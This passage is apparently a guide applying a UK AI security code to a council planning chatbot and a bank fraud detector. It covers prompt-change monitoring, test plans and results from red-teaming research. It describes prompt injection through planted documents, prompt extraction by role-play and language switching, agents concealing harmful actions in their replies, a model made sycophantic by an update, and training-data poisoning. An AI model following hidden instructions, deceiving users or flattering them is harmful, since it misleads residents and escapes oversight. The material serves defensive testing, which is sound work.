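xAI could give the time of the May change to within minutes, so it probably had some record of it. It did not disclose who made the change. The account comes from xAI itself, but if it is accurate, the main failure was that an employee could change the live prompt without a review. A log would not have stopped that. It could have shortened the incident if it had triggered an alert that someone acted on at three in the morning.

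In response, xAI promised extra checks on prompt changes and a team to watch for problems around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Under Provision 8.3, Developers "may" similarly share the log with System Operators and End-users. Publication lets outsiders comment on each change, but they can't tell whether the published prompt is the one in use.

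For its own chatbot, the council can automate the comparison between the live prompt and the approved one. A small program outside the chatbot could check the live prompt's hash every five minutes and alert the digital team if it differs from the last approved entry. The program should run under an account that the people who edit the prompt can't control. Otherwise, someone who bypasses the review could also switch off the alert.

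## Security testing before release (Principle 9)

The council's prompt log records which version of the prompt is live, but only tests can show how the chatbot behaves under attack. The code requires three tests.

| Provision | Who tests, and when | Council's chatbot | Fraud detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1 | The Developer, before release | The supplier tests its model; the council tests the chatbot it built | The company tests the trained detector |
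| 7.3 | Anyone who intends to use a released model | The council runs its own evaluation of the supplier's model | The company repeats the evaluation of the open model it downloaded |
| 9.2 | The System Operator, before deployment | The council tests the chatbot with its live settings | Each bank tests the scores inside its own payment system |

All three are requirements, but none sets a number of tests, a list of attacks or a passing score. The introduction to Principle 10 makes it slightly less clear that testing is required, because it says organisations "should also consider" testing before deployment. Provision 9.2 uses "shall", so it is safer to treat the test as compulsory.

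The council is both a Developer and a System Operator, so it has to meet 9.1 and 9.2. Test copies rarely match the live system exactly, because they tend to have sample documents and looser permissions, so one round of testing would rarely cover both. The council could run most of its attacks on the test copy and repeat a shorter set on the final configuration before residents get access.

For 7.3, Sotiropoulos lets a chatbot's developers consult the provider's evaluations instead of running their own, which is hard to reconcile with the word "re-run". The council already has 240 evaluation questions, so running them on each model it considers would take little effort. In his fraud example, new money-laundering rules make smaller payments suspicious, and the company reruns its evaluation to see how far the unchanged detector has fallen behind.

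### Why a supplier's results do not carry over

The supplier tested its model without the council's prompt, planning documents or booking tool, and each of these affects what an attacker can achieve. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how much an attack's success depends on the task. CAISI staff tried to make an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out five harmful tasks. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between tasks. An average over a supplier's chosen tasks is therefore weak evidence about whether a hidden line can make the chatbot cancel an appointment.

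The supplier's figure can also overstate the risk to the council. The council has cut the chatbot's permissions, so a hijacked model can do less there than in the supplier's test.

Further training can invalidate a supplier's test results. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o plot summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books. The standard model never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words. The researchers then trained GPT-4o and two other commercial models to expand summaries into full text. The retrained models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books that were not in the new training data. Training on one novelist's work led models to reproduce text from books by more than 30 other authors. Training on machine-written stories had much less effect.

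A supplier may thus report truthfully that its model doesn't reproduce training data, but the model may start to do so after a customer fine-tunes it. The council doesn't fine-tune models, but if it starts, it should redo all testing for training-data leaks.

### A test plan for the chatbot

The test cases come from the threat model, and the plan turns each one into an attempt with an outcome that a tester can check. The numbers below are illustrative, and all the residents, appointments and planted documents are dummy data.

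| Test | What the tester does | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional penetration test | Attacks the website, API and cloud settings; calls the booking system with the chatbot's own login | No unresolved serious flaw; the booking system refuses every forbidden request |
| Planted instructions | Hides instructions in 60 documents (invisible text, scans, tables), then asks ordinary questions that retrieve them, five times each | No forbidden action and no false planning status in 300 trials |
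| System prompt (9.4) | Asks for the prompt outright, in pieces, through role-play and in other languages | Nothing comes out that the council could not safely publish |
| Other people's data (9.4) | Puts unique phrases in one resident's conversation, then tries to obtain them from another session | No phrase ever appears |
| Influence (9.4.1) | Claims to be a planning officer; tries to change later answers through feedback or booking notes | No extra rights, and no effect on any other user |
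| Malformed input | Sends empty, enormous and garbled messages and damaged files | A plain error message with no internal details |
| Overload | Sends ten times the expected traffic, then thousands of messages from one address | Other residents get answers within ten seconds; the bill stays under the daily cap |

Sotiropoulos would have the council include indirect injection through uploaded PDFs in its annual penetration test and run automated tests whenever the software changes. The council should set these criteria before testing starts, as with the unacceptable outcomes under 2.2.

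The criteria need different amounts of evidence. The booking system applies fixed rules, so testers normally need to try each forbidden request only once. The model may follow a hidden instruction only occasionally, so testers have to repeat those attempts and count how many succeed.

Testers should look for failures in the booking log as well as the conversation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final reply gave no hint of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times. A tester who read only the replies would have missed the concealed attacks.

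Provision 9.4.1 is harder to turn into a test because DSIT doesn't define "unintended influence over the system". Every resident influences the chatbot's answers by asking questions. The plan treats influence as unintended if it gives a user extra rights or affects someone else. For the fraud detector, Sotiropoulos worries about compromised insiders and would limit which input variables a bank's staff can change. A tester could log in as an analyst, alter a payment's details and see whether the detector accepts the change.

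### What a clean result proves

Suppose all 300 trials with planted instructions pass. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

If a system completes 300 test trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure in at least 95% of such test runs. For any run of *n* trials without a failure, the bound is approximately 3/*n*.

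If the chatbot answers 10,000 queries a day, a failure rate of up to 1% means up to about 100 failures a day. The true number could be zero, but 300 trials aren't enough to show that. To support a claim of at most one failure a day, the council would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is feasible with a script but not by hand. A single failure among the 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%. The council then has to fix the cause and run new trials, because repeating the test until no failures appear would make the bound meaningless.

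The 300 trials may also provide less evidence than 300 independent trials would, because the plan uses 60 documents five times each. If the model always resists or always obeys a given document, the repeats add no information, and the bound is the one for 60 trials, about 5%, or 500 failures a day.

Repeating attacks is still worthwhile. When CAISI tried each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have worked, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. The council needs to repeat attacks as well as vary them.

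All 300 trials were attacks, but nearly all residents ask honest questions, so an ordinary day should bring far fewer than 100 failures. A total of 100 becomes realistic if an attacker plants instructions in documents that residents often retrieve.

### Attackers who adapt

Even this bound is optimistic, because it assumes that future attacks resemble the tested ones. A real attacker studies each refusal, changes the approach and reuses whatever works. Once the attacker finds a weakness that random attempts would hit once in 10,000 tries, it can cause a failure nearly every time.

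*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's safety rules). Most of the original papers had reported near-zero success rates for attackers. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, trained attack models and a competition with more than 500 participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

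Two of the defences rely on prompts that mark or repeat trusted text. Fixed attacks beat them as little as 1% of the time, but adapted attacks beat them over 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adapted ones. Of four filters that scan for attacks, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time. The researchers used plenty of computing power and had access to the filters' confidence scores, which someone attacking the council wouldn't normally have. Still, the rise from 2% to 96% shows that passing a fixed test isn't enough reason to rely on a defence.

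CAISI saw a similar jump when it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute also developed new attacks for that model, and the strongest of these succeeded 81% of the time.

Models have become more resistant since then. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a paper on training models to rank instructions by authority, tested this with 127 people who could refine their attacks. It reports that the training cut their success rate from 36.2% to 11.7%, and that adding an output monitor cut it further to 7.1%. In the competition Dziemian and colleagues studied, between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Successes kept growing roughly in line with attempts, so the participants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

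Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that, by autumn 2026, attacks from that competition platform worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then built a stronger attacker from 16 AI agents that shared notes, and gave it up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios.

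When weaker Gemini models ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted it in all 100 scenarios for the first 150 attempts. When Gemini 4 Argon ran the attack against itself, it resisted in 87 scenarios after 150 attempts and 66 after all 320. Three models with downloadable weights resisted in only one scenario. A model can therefore get a perfect score just because the tester was too weak.

The agents were trying to trigger harmless but irrelevant actions, and Google's defences outside the model were switched off, so a finished product might do better. But attackers are also improving. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that people collectively broke every scenario in a selected set, while automated search broke 69%. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that by July 2026, OpenAI's automated attacker was substantially outperforming human testers on scenarios from the competition, but that people may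 still find kinds of attack the automated attacker misses.

Free collections of attacks are a weak substitute. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, an open model, choosing ones that had failed on every closed model. A council with a closed model could therefore pass all 95 and learn almost nothing. Attacks that beat robust models are more useful because they often work on weaker models too, while attacks that beat weaker models are less likely to work on robust ones, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Variety also matters, because a test that leaves out a whole technique can overstate robustness, however well it adapts the techniques it does use (*AutoPI*, 2026).

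The council should therefore tell its testers to adapt their attacks, and the test report should state the effort as well as the result. A reader learns much more from "two testers, five days, 4,000 attempts, full knowledge of the prompt, no forbidden action" than from "passed".

### What models still give away

Under 9.4, Developers should check that outputs don't let System Operators or End-users reverse engineer the training data or non-public parts of the model. Sotiropoulos also applies this to system prompts, which leak very easily.

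*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,200 public applications on six commercial platforms. Between 81% and 93.5% of the applications on each platform revealed their system prompts. About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions meant to prevent this. Even if all 136 applications that didn't leak also had such instructions, the instructions failed in about 80% of the applications that had them. Most leaks exposed only how the application works, but 1.6% included access secrets such as API keys.

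The newest audit, *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026), tested models instead of applications. It gave 363 models a secret code with strict instructions to protect it, and an AI agent steered by a researcher extracted the code from 296 of them. A model counted as leaking if it disclosed the code once, so the result doesn't show how often each model would leak. More than half of the successful attacks involved switching from English to another language, most often French, so the council's plan includes other languages.

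The council should write its system prompt as if residents will read it, and leave out keys and passwords. Ordinary code is better than the model at withholding a particular string. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model eventually broke, while a filter that checked each response in application code let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter suits a fixed string like a key, but would probably have more trouble with a confidential rule that the model can paraphrase.

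Models can also reveal their training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments from 2025 that extracted 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. The team extracted 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without bypassing safeguards, and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. These models are now old, and most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. A famous novel also probably appears many times in training data, which makes it easier to memorise than one resident's letter.

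A model can still reveal personal details. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes giving GPT-J, an older open model, a blank email header 5,000 times. The replies contained 374 real email addresses from GPT-J's training data. Models also invent plausible addresses, so a tester has to check each one against that data. The council can't do this for its supplier's model, but it can ask the supplier for results and test for leaks from its own documents and conversations.

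The fraud detector produces no text, so the company has to look for leaks in the scores. It can mix payments from the training set with similar ones that were left out of it, and try to tell them apart by score. Guessing would be right half the time. If the company does much better than that, the scores reveal whose payments were in the training set. It should check confirmed frauds separately, because an average across all payments could hide a leak about victims. If the exact scores reveal too much, the company can report risk bands instead and repeat the test.

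Provisions 9.4 and 9.4.1 are only recommendations, so a Developer could meet the requirement in 9.1 with a security assessment that doesn't test for leaks. Provision 5.4 still requires the Developer to protect sensitive data, but a buyer who cares about leakage should ask for the 9.4 results.

### Independent testers and shared findings

Provision 9.2.1 recommends independent security testers with skills relevant to the AI system. Independence helps because people who wrote a prompt tend to test the attacks they already had in mind. Sotiropoulos suggests accredited penetration testers and points to the NCSC's CHECK scheme. Accreditation in ordinary penetration testing doesn't guarantee experience with language models, so the council should ask for an example of earlier work on a similar system.

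*Render Before Reading* (2026), a paper on a defence against prompt injection, gives an idea of what testing costs. Seven specialists spent 144 hours and submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 worked on at least one model. The work cost about $20,000, or roughly $140 an hour. At that rate, 32 hours of testing would cost the council about $4,400. If that is too much, two councils could test each other's chatbots, so that each is at least tested by people who didn't build it.

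Developers should also share their findings with System Operators (9.3). In Sotiropoulos's example, the fraud company tells the banks that its detector catches fewer disguised payments when the money goes to a vendor the customer has used before. A bank can then test such payments itself and add a fixed rule for them. To be useful, the report should state the version tested, the kinds of attack, the number of attempts and any failures that remain. The company should send it in confidence.

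The recommendation covers only Developers sharing findings with System Operators. A bank that discovers a weakness in the detector has no matching duty to tell the company, although the same weakness probably affects the other banks. The company can use its contracts to ask the banks for their test findings.

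## User information and update handling (Principles 10 and 11)

Security tests show the council where its chatbot fails. Residents need some of that information too, because they have to decide whether to rely on an answer. Four requirements in Principle 10 cover what System Operators must tell End-users. (Provision 10.3, on helping people after an incident, fits better with Principle 12.)

Under 10.1, the organisation must tell users where and how it will use, access and store their data, including whether anyone will read it or retrain a model on it. Under 10.2, it must give them guidance on using and configuring the system, including appropriate use, limitations and likely failures (10.2.1). It must also tell users about security updates without being asked (10.2.2). For example, Sotiropoulos suggests telling staff when their organisation switches off a chatbot's email function because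 an attacker abused it.

All this information has to be accessible. Sotiropoulos suggests documents that meet WCAG 2.1, the international guidelines for making web content usable by people with disabilities. He often proposes a downloadable PDF, but a resident on a phone is more likely to read a few lines in the chat window.

### A notice for the council's chatbot

The council can't write an honest notice until its model supplier has answered some questions:

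- Where does the supplier store residents' questions, and for how long?
- Can its staff or partners read them, and does it train models on them?
- What are the model's known limits and failure modes?
- Which version will the council use, and when might the supplier retire it?
- How will the supplier announce security changes?

Provisions 10.1 and 10.2 require an external Developer to give System Operators the information they need for their users. The code is voluntary, so the council should put the supplier's answers in the contract. If the supplier won't say how long it keeps users' questions, the council should state in the notice that the supplier may keep them.

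The notice could read as follows (the dates and periods are illustrative):

> This chatbot uses AI to answer questions about planning applications. It can also suggest an appointment, which you confirm on the next page. It works best if you ask about one application at a time and give its reference number. We keep your conversation on UK servers for 90 days, and our digital team may read it to investigate problems. We also send your questions to the company that supplies the AI. It keeps them in the UK for 30 days, its staff can't read them, and it doesn't train its models on them. Please don't type in anyone else's personal details. The chatbot sometimes gets things wrong, especially in unusual cases, and text hidden in a planning document can mislead it. Its answers are not planning decisions, so check the planning register or call us before you rely on one. On 1 December we stopped the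 chatbot from reading scanned documents, because scans can contain hidden instructions. It may now miss information in older files. On 18 January we will switch to a new AI model, which you can already try on our test page.

Residents don't log in, so the council can't email them about changes. The last paragraph therefore has to stay where people will see it when they open the chat. Planning officers need a longer guide that explains how to report an odd answer and who may change the system prompt.

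### Why a model update differs from a patch

Training a language model to correct one fault, such as agreeing with false statements, can spoil answers that used to be right, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of weights and each weight affects many different answers. By contrast, a programmer can fix an SQL injection flaw in the council's booking form by rewriting the faulty line and leaving the rest of the program alone.

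A total score can hide this damage. Suppose the current model answers 233 of the council's 240 test questions correctly, and a new release answers 235. The new release may have fixed six errors and introduced four. If one of those four is a wrong deadline for objections, residents could be worse off, so the council should compare the two models' answers question by question.

In *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one developer complains about losing the only model that did a particular task reliably. The newer Gemini 3 Flash reportedly hallucinated 90% of the time on the same task. This is one person's experience with one task, but a provider's general test results probably wouldn't reveal such a problem.

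An update can also change a model's manner. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that had made it too eager to please. Critics found one version of GPT-4o so agreeable that it was borderline sycophantic (Fortune, 2026). A planning chatbot with this fault might reassure a resident who writes, "My extension doesn't need permission, does it?" Tests that simulate attacks would miss this because the resident's question isn't an attack. The council should include some questions with false assumptions in its test set.

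A hosted model can change without the customer doing anything. According to its release notes, Google began sending all requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October 2026. It had released 3.7 Flash only eight weeks earlier, and the notes contain no advance warning of the change. A council that had tested 3.7 Flash and selected it by name would have had a model it had not tested answering residents.

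### Choosing a remedy

Suppose a tester finds that a hidden line in a planning document can make the chatbot give residents a fraudster's phone number for paying fees. The council has five possible remedies.

| Remedy | What it means here | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Ordinary code removes any phone number that isn't on the council's list | Doesn't depend on the model's cooperation | Only catches what code can recognise |
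| Prompt change | The system prompt allows only numbers from that list | Takes minutes and is easy to undo | An injection may override it |
| Fine-tuning | The supplier trains the model to resist such instructions | Can help against many different wordings | Slow, offers no guarantee and may spoil other answers |
| Rollback | The council returns to an earlier model or prompt | Restores behaviour the council has already tested | Only helps if a recent change caused the flaw |
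| Withdrawal | The council turns off the document search or the whole chatbot | Stops the harm immediately | Residents lose a service |

The council could turn off the document search the same day, build the filter and test it with disguised numbers, such as ones spelled out in words. It could then turn the search back on.

The fraud company holds its own weights, so fine-tuning is a more natural remedy there. Customers of hosted models have less control. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, and even active customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models stop working when OpenAI retires the underlying model.

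Rollback has a similar limit, because a customer can't return to a model that its provider has retired. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models, but that doesn't keep them available to customers. Rollback can also bring back an older flaw. If the fraud company rolled its detector back from version 5.0 to version 4.2, it would restore a model that may have learned from the fake shops in the poisoned register.

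Provision 11.1 requires Developers to provide security updates "where possible" and notify System Operators, who must deliver the updates to End-users. This works well for the ordinary software around a model, which Sotiropoulos suggests patching weekly. But nobody can supply a complete patch for prompt injection, so the council depends more on 11.1.1, which requires Developers to have contingency plans for such cases.

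In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, an old version of the fraud detector runs on a platform that the company can't upgrade. The company isolates it from other systems and monitors it more closely. Isolation limits the damage from a break-in, but it doesn't stop thieves from disguising their payments. The plan should also include fixed payment rules and a date for shutting the old version down.

The council's plan could fit on one page. It would name who may turn off the chatbot at a weekend and which events justify it, such as the chatbot showing one resident's details to another. It would also direct residents to the register's search page and an ordinary booking form while the chatbot is off.

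### Deciding whether an update is major

Provision 11.2 recommends that Developers treat a major update as a new model and repeat the security testing, but DSIT doesn't define "major". Version numbers are a poor guide, because each provider decides how to number its own releases.

A workable test is to call an update major if it does any of the following:

- changes the weights of any model in the system;
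- gives the system something new to read or do;
- opens it to a new group of users;
- removes or weakens a safeguard.

For any other update, the organisation runs a short set of security tests and treats the update as major if the results get worse, though some cases are borderline.

| Update | Major? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier releases a new version under the same model name | Yes | The weights have changed |
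| The council replaces the embedding model used for document search | Yes | The chatbot will retrieve different passages |
| The council changes one sentence about tone in the system prompt | Only if the short tests get worse | Small changes in wording can have side effects |
| The council patches a code library | Usually not | It is major if the patch changes how the software enforces the chatbot's permissions |
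| The company retrains the detector each month on the same banks' payments | Yes | The weights have changed, and the new batch may contain poisoned data |
| A bank raises its threshold for holding payments from 0.90 to 0.95 | Yes | It weakens a safeguard, although the model is the same |

Hiring outside testers for every major update would be expensive in the last two cases, but provision 11.2 doesn't specify how extensive the new testing must be. The company could run automated attacks after each monthly retraining and hire testers only when it adds a new source of data. When it changes the threshold, the bank could rerun the tests with disguised payments and count how many more get through.

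The council has less choice when its supplier releases a new model, because provision 7.3 requires the council to re-run its evaluation whether or not the update is major.

How much testing an update needs also depends on what the system does. Microsoft advises customers to upgrade high-risk or regulated systems manually, after explicit certification. It says important systems can upgrade when the old version expires, and low-risk ones as soon as a new default appears. A bank's fraud detector, for example, belongs in the first group.

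### Fixed versions and notice periods

Provision 11.3 recommends that Developers help System Operators evaluate model changes, for example through preview access and versioned APIs. With a versioned API, the customer requests an exact release, such as `claude-opus-4-5-20251101`. An alias such as `gemini-flash-latest` instead points to whichever model the provider currently selects. Google moved that alias to a new model in January 2026 and again in May.

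Google's 2025 guide *Gemini models* recommends using a specific stable version for most live applications. The council should follow that advice, but even a fixed version is available only until the provider retires it. Anthropic explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and AWS's *Model lifecycle* set minimum notice periods for retiring models, as does OpenAI. Google's notice periods vary, according to its release notes and the later ones copied in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Microsoft upgrades many customers automatically.

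| Provider | Notice before retirement | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for general models and 3 for specialised ones; sometimes only 2 weeks for previews | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Requests fail |
| Google (Gemini API) | 14 days for Gemini 4 Argon, 29 for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google sends requests to another model |
| Microsoft | At least 30 days for previews; general releases have an 18-month lifecycle | Standard deployments upgrade automatically |
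| AWS | 6 months or 45 days for models launched since 7 September 2026 | Under the policy for older models, AWS lets requests fail |

If requests to a retired model fail, the chatbot visibly goes offline, whereas rerouting them keeps it online with a model that the council may never have tested. Failure is usually safer for a system that can take actions or that handles personal data, provided that the council has a fallback. Customers on Microsoft's government cloud can choose either outcome, because a deployment that opts out of automatic upgrades returns errors once its model is retired (Microsoft).

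Preview access isn't always possible either. Microsoft warns that an automatic upgrade can happen before the new version is separately available in the customer's region, so the customer might be unable to test it before it goes live.

Providers can also change or depart from their published notice periods. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave API customers three months' notice of the end of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although its stated minimum for general models is six. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the retirement page gives no reason. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months, compared with 60 days now. Google described its Gemini 2.5 models as "not deprecated" on 18 September, then deprecated two of them on 2 November. A customer that needs a particular notice period should have it written into the contract.

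These notice periods limit how much warning the council can give its users. Provision 7.4 requires System Operators to tell End-users before they update a model, and Sotiropoulos suggests at least a month's notice and a month-long preview. Suppose the council's chatbot used Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic announced on 23 November 2026 that it would retire the model on 22 January 2027. To give residents a month's notice and preview, the council would have to choose a replacement, test it and open the preview by 22 December, 29 days after the announcement. With 14 days' notice from a provider, the council couldn't give residents a month.

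The month's notice is only Sotiropoulos's suggestion, and a council that has found a serious flaw shouldn't wait that long to replace the model. It can post a notice and switch models the same day. An assessor can check compliance with 7.4 by comparing the dates of the notices with the dates of model changes in the prompt log.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Willison relayed the concern that this could be a sudden loss for people who relied on the model for personal advice. OpenAI (2026) reports that it restored GPT-4o after some paying users said they needed more time to move their work. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would retire the model on 13 February. Fortune estimated that about 100,000 people still used it every day. Fifteen days' notice satisfies the wording of provision 7.4 but is only about half of what Sotiropoulos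 recommends.

### Open models that people have already downloaded

The Developer of an open model can publish a corrected version but can't change or recall copies that people have already downloaded, and it usually doesn't know who has them. Sotiropoulos suggests announcing updates in the model's changelog and on a mailing list. For customers who can't stop using an old version, he recommends running it in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems.

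A corrected base model wouldn't repair the fraud detector, because the company trained the detector from the old weights. The company would have to train a new detector from the corrected model and test it as a major update. Any bank that runs the detector on its own servers would then have to install the new file.

On the other hand, nobody can reroute or retire a downloaded model from outside, so the company can keep using a version it has tested for as long as it likes. Because a bank can also keep using a flawed version, the company should record which version each bank runs and set a deadline in its contracts for installing security updates.

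## Monitoring, incident response and recovery (Principle 12)

A deadline for installing security updates only helps once someone has noticed that a version is flawed. Principle 12 covers how organisations notice such flaws, but only one of its four provisions is a requirement. Under 12.1, System Operators shall log what the system and its users do, to support compliance checks, investigations and vulnerability fixes. Under 12.2, they "should" analyse those logs for anomalies, breaches and unexpected behaviour. The council could record everything its chatbot does, never open the logs, and still meet the requirement. The logs would help it investigate a resident's complaint afterwards, but they wouldn't alert anyone to an attack in progress.

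### What to log

To investigate a bad answer, the council has to reconstruct what the model read, what it wrote and what it tried to do.

| Log entry | What it helps to establish | Personal data? |
|---|---|---|
| Time, session number and network address | Whether many odd requests came from one place | Usually |
| The resident's question | Whether someone typed an injection | Often |
| Identifiers and versions of the retrieved documents | Which document held a hidden instruction | Rarely |
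| Versions of the model and system prompt | Whether a recent change caused the problem | No |
| Each tool call, with its inputs and result | What the model tried to do, and whether the booking system refused | Yes, for bookings |
| The answer | What the chatbot told the resident | Sometimes |

The booking software should record the tool calls itself, because the model's description of them could be false if the model were hijacked.

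Data protection law requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, which is called data minimisation. Sotiropoulos applies this strictly to chatbots, recommending that organisations log metadata such as timestamps, session numbers and response times, and leave out full prompts and responses unless they are anonymised or explicitly necessary for troubleshooting. This protects residents but removes the best evidence of prompt injection, which is the text itself. The metadata wouldn't show, for example, that someone asked for another resident's appointment. Anonymising the text is only a partial solution, because a question about a wheelchair ramp at a particular address can identify a household without naming anyone.

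As with the audit trail, the council can keep the text for a shorter time than the other entries. It already promises to delete conversations after 90 days, but it could keep the metadata, document identifiers and tool calls for a year, the period Sotiropoulos suggests for chat metadata. When a conversation triggers an alert, the software would copy it into an incident file with its own deletion date. If the council discovers an attack after four months, it will still know which sessions retrieved the malicious document, but not what the chatbot told those residents.

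### Alerts that people can act on

Nobody can read 10,000 conversations a day, so people need software to select which ones to review. Suppose, for illustration, that five of those conversations contain an injection, and a scanner flags 80% of injections and 1% of the other conversations. The digital team would get about 104 alerts a day, of which four would be real. Many people would stop checking the alerts after a week.

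Alerts on actions are more useful. Since the council cut the chatbot's permissions, a conversation with an honest user should almost never lead to an attempt to cancel someone else's appointment. Even one refused request of that kind is worth investigating, though some may turn out to be ordinary model errors.

For the fraud detector, Sotiropoulos suggests an alert when the model flags unusually many payments in a short time. This would reveal a malfunction or a sudden rise in fraud. But thieves who evade or poison the detector want it to flag fewer payments, so the company also needs an alert for unusually low numbers.

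### Measuring drift

Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs or in how well it performs. Provision 12.4 recommends that System Operators and Developers track performance over time, so that they notice any sudden or gradual change in behaviour that might weaken security. For the fraud detector, the best measure is the share of frauds it catches, but a bank may need weeks to confirm a fraud. The detector's scores are available immediately, so the company can watch those in the meantime.

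Lenders have long used the population stability index to check whether credit scores have shifted. The company sorts its scores into bands and compares each band's share of payments with its share in a reference period:

index = Σ (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected)

Suppose the shares of low, medium and high scores move from 50, 30 and 20% to 40, 30 and 30%.

| Score band | Expected | Actual | Contribution to the index |
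|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.40 / 0.50) = 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.041 |
| Total | | | 0.063 |

No contribution can be negative, so a fall in one band can't cancel out a rise in another. As a rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a major shift. These thresholds are misleading here, because the index is only 0.063 even though the high band has grown by half. If analysts review every payment in that band, they have 50% more work, and tired reviewers miss more errors. The company should therefore set a separate alarm for the size of the high band.

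Small samples cause the opposite problem. With ten bands and only 100 payments, random variation alone produces an index of about 0.09 on average.

A slow attack can also stay below the alarm level. For example, poisoned data could make the detector more lenient with each monthly retraining, moving two percentage points of payments from the high band to the low band each time.

| Month | Low / medium / high | Index against previous month | Index against month 0 |
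|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 / 30 / 18% | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 56 / 30 / 14% | 0.003 | 0.028 |
| 5 | 60 / 30 / 10% | 0.004 | 0.088 |
| 6 | 62 / 30 / 8% | 0.005 | 0.136 |
| 9 | 68 / 30 / 2% | 0.014 | 0.470 |

If the company compares each month with the one before, it never gets an alarm, even though the high band shrinks by 90%. If it compares each month with a fixed reference period, it gets an alarm, but not until month six.

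Real attackers would probably be harder to spot because fraud is rare. If 200 payments in 100,000 are fraudulent and all of them drop from the high band to the low band, the detector has become useless, but the index is only about 0.00003, too small to show up as drift in the scores.

The company can partly solve this by calculating the index for narrower groups. If the shares for night-time payments under £25 went from 50%, 30% and 20% to 80%, 15% and 5%, the index for that group would be 0.45. But the company has to choose the right groups, and if it watches hundreds of them, some will trigger alarms by chance. It should also run a fixed set of known frauds through the live detector every week to test directly whether the model still catches them, though this can't reveal a weakness to kinds of fraud that aren't in the set.

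The chatbot's performance may drift if the supplier replaces the model, or as new planning documents arrive every week. Sotiropoulos sees no need for drift detection in the chatbot because the organisation doesn't train the model on users' prompts, but that rules out only one cause of drift. The council could rerun its 240 test questions weekly and track how often residents give up on the chatbot and ask for an officer. Sotiropoulos recommends tracking such escalations as a sign of gradual decline.

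### Monitoring a model's internal states

Provision 12.3 recommends that organisations monitor a model's "internal states" where this could help them deal with security threats. In a neural network, these are the many intermediate numbers computed between receiving an input and producing an output. One common method is to record these numbers for inputs with and without a hidden instruction, then train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier can then check live inputs and may raise an alert even when the model's answer looks normal.

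Only someone who runs the model can do this monitoring. The council sends text to an API and gets text back, so Sotiropoulos marks the provision as needing no action for a chatbot like this one. The supplier could monitor the model, and the council can ask whether it does so and whether it passes alerts on to customers.

The fraud company has its own model weights, and Sotiropoulos suggests that it track the importance of features such as amount, location and type of merchant. A sudden drop in the importance of location could mean that thieves are hiding their location, or that someone has tampered with the model. To separate these causes, the company can measure importance on both live payments and a fixed set of old ones. Importance on the fixed set changes only if the model does, so a drop that appears only on live payments comes from a change in the payments.

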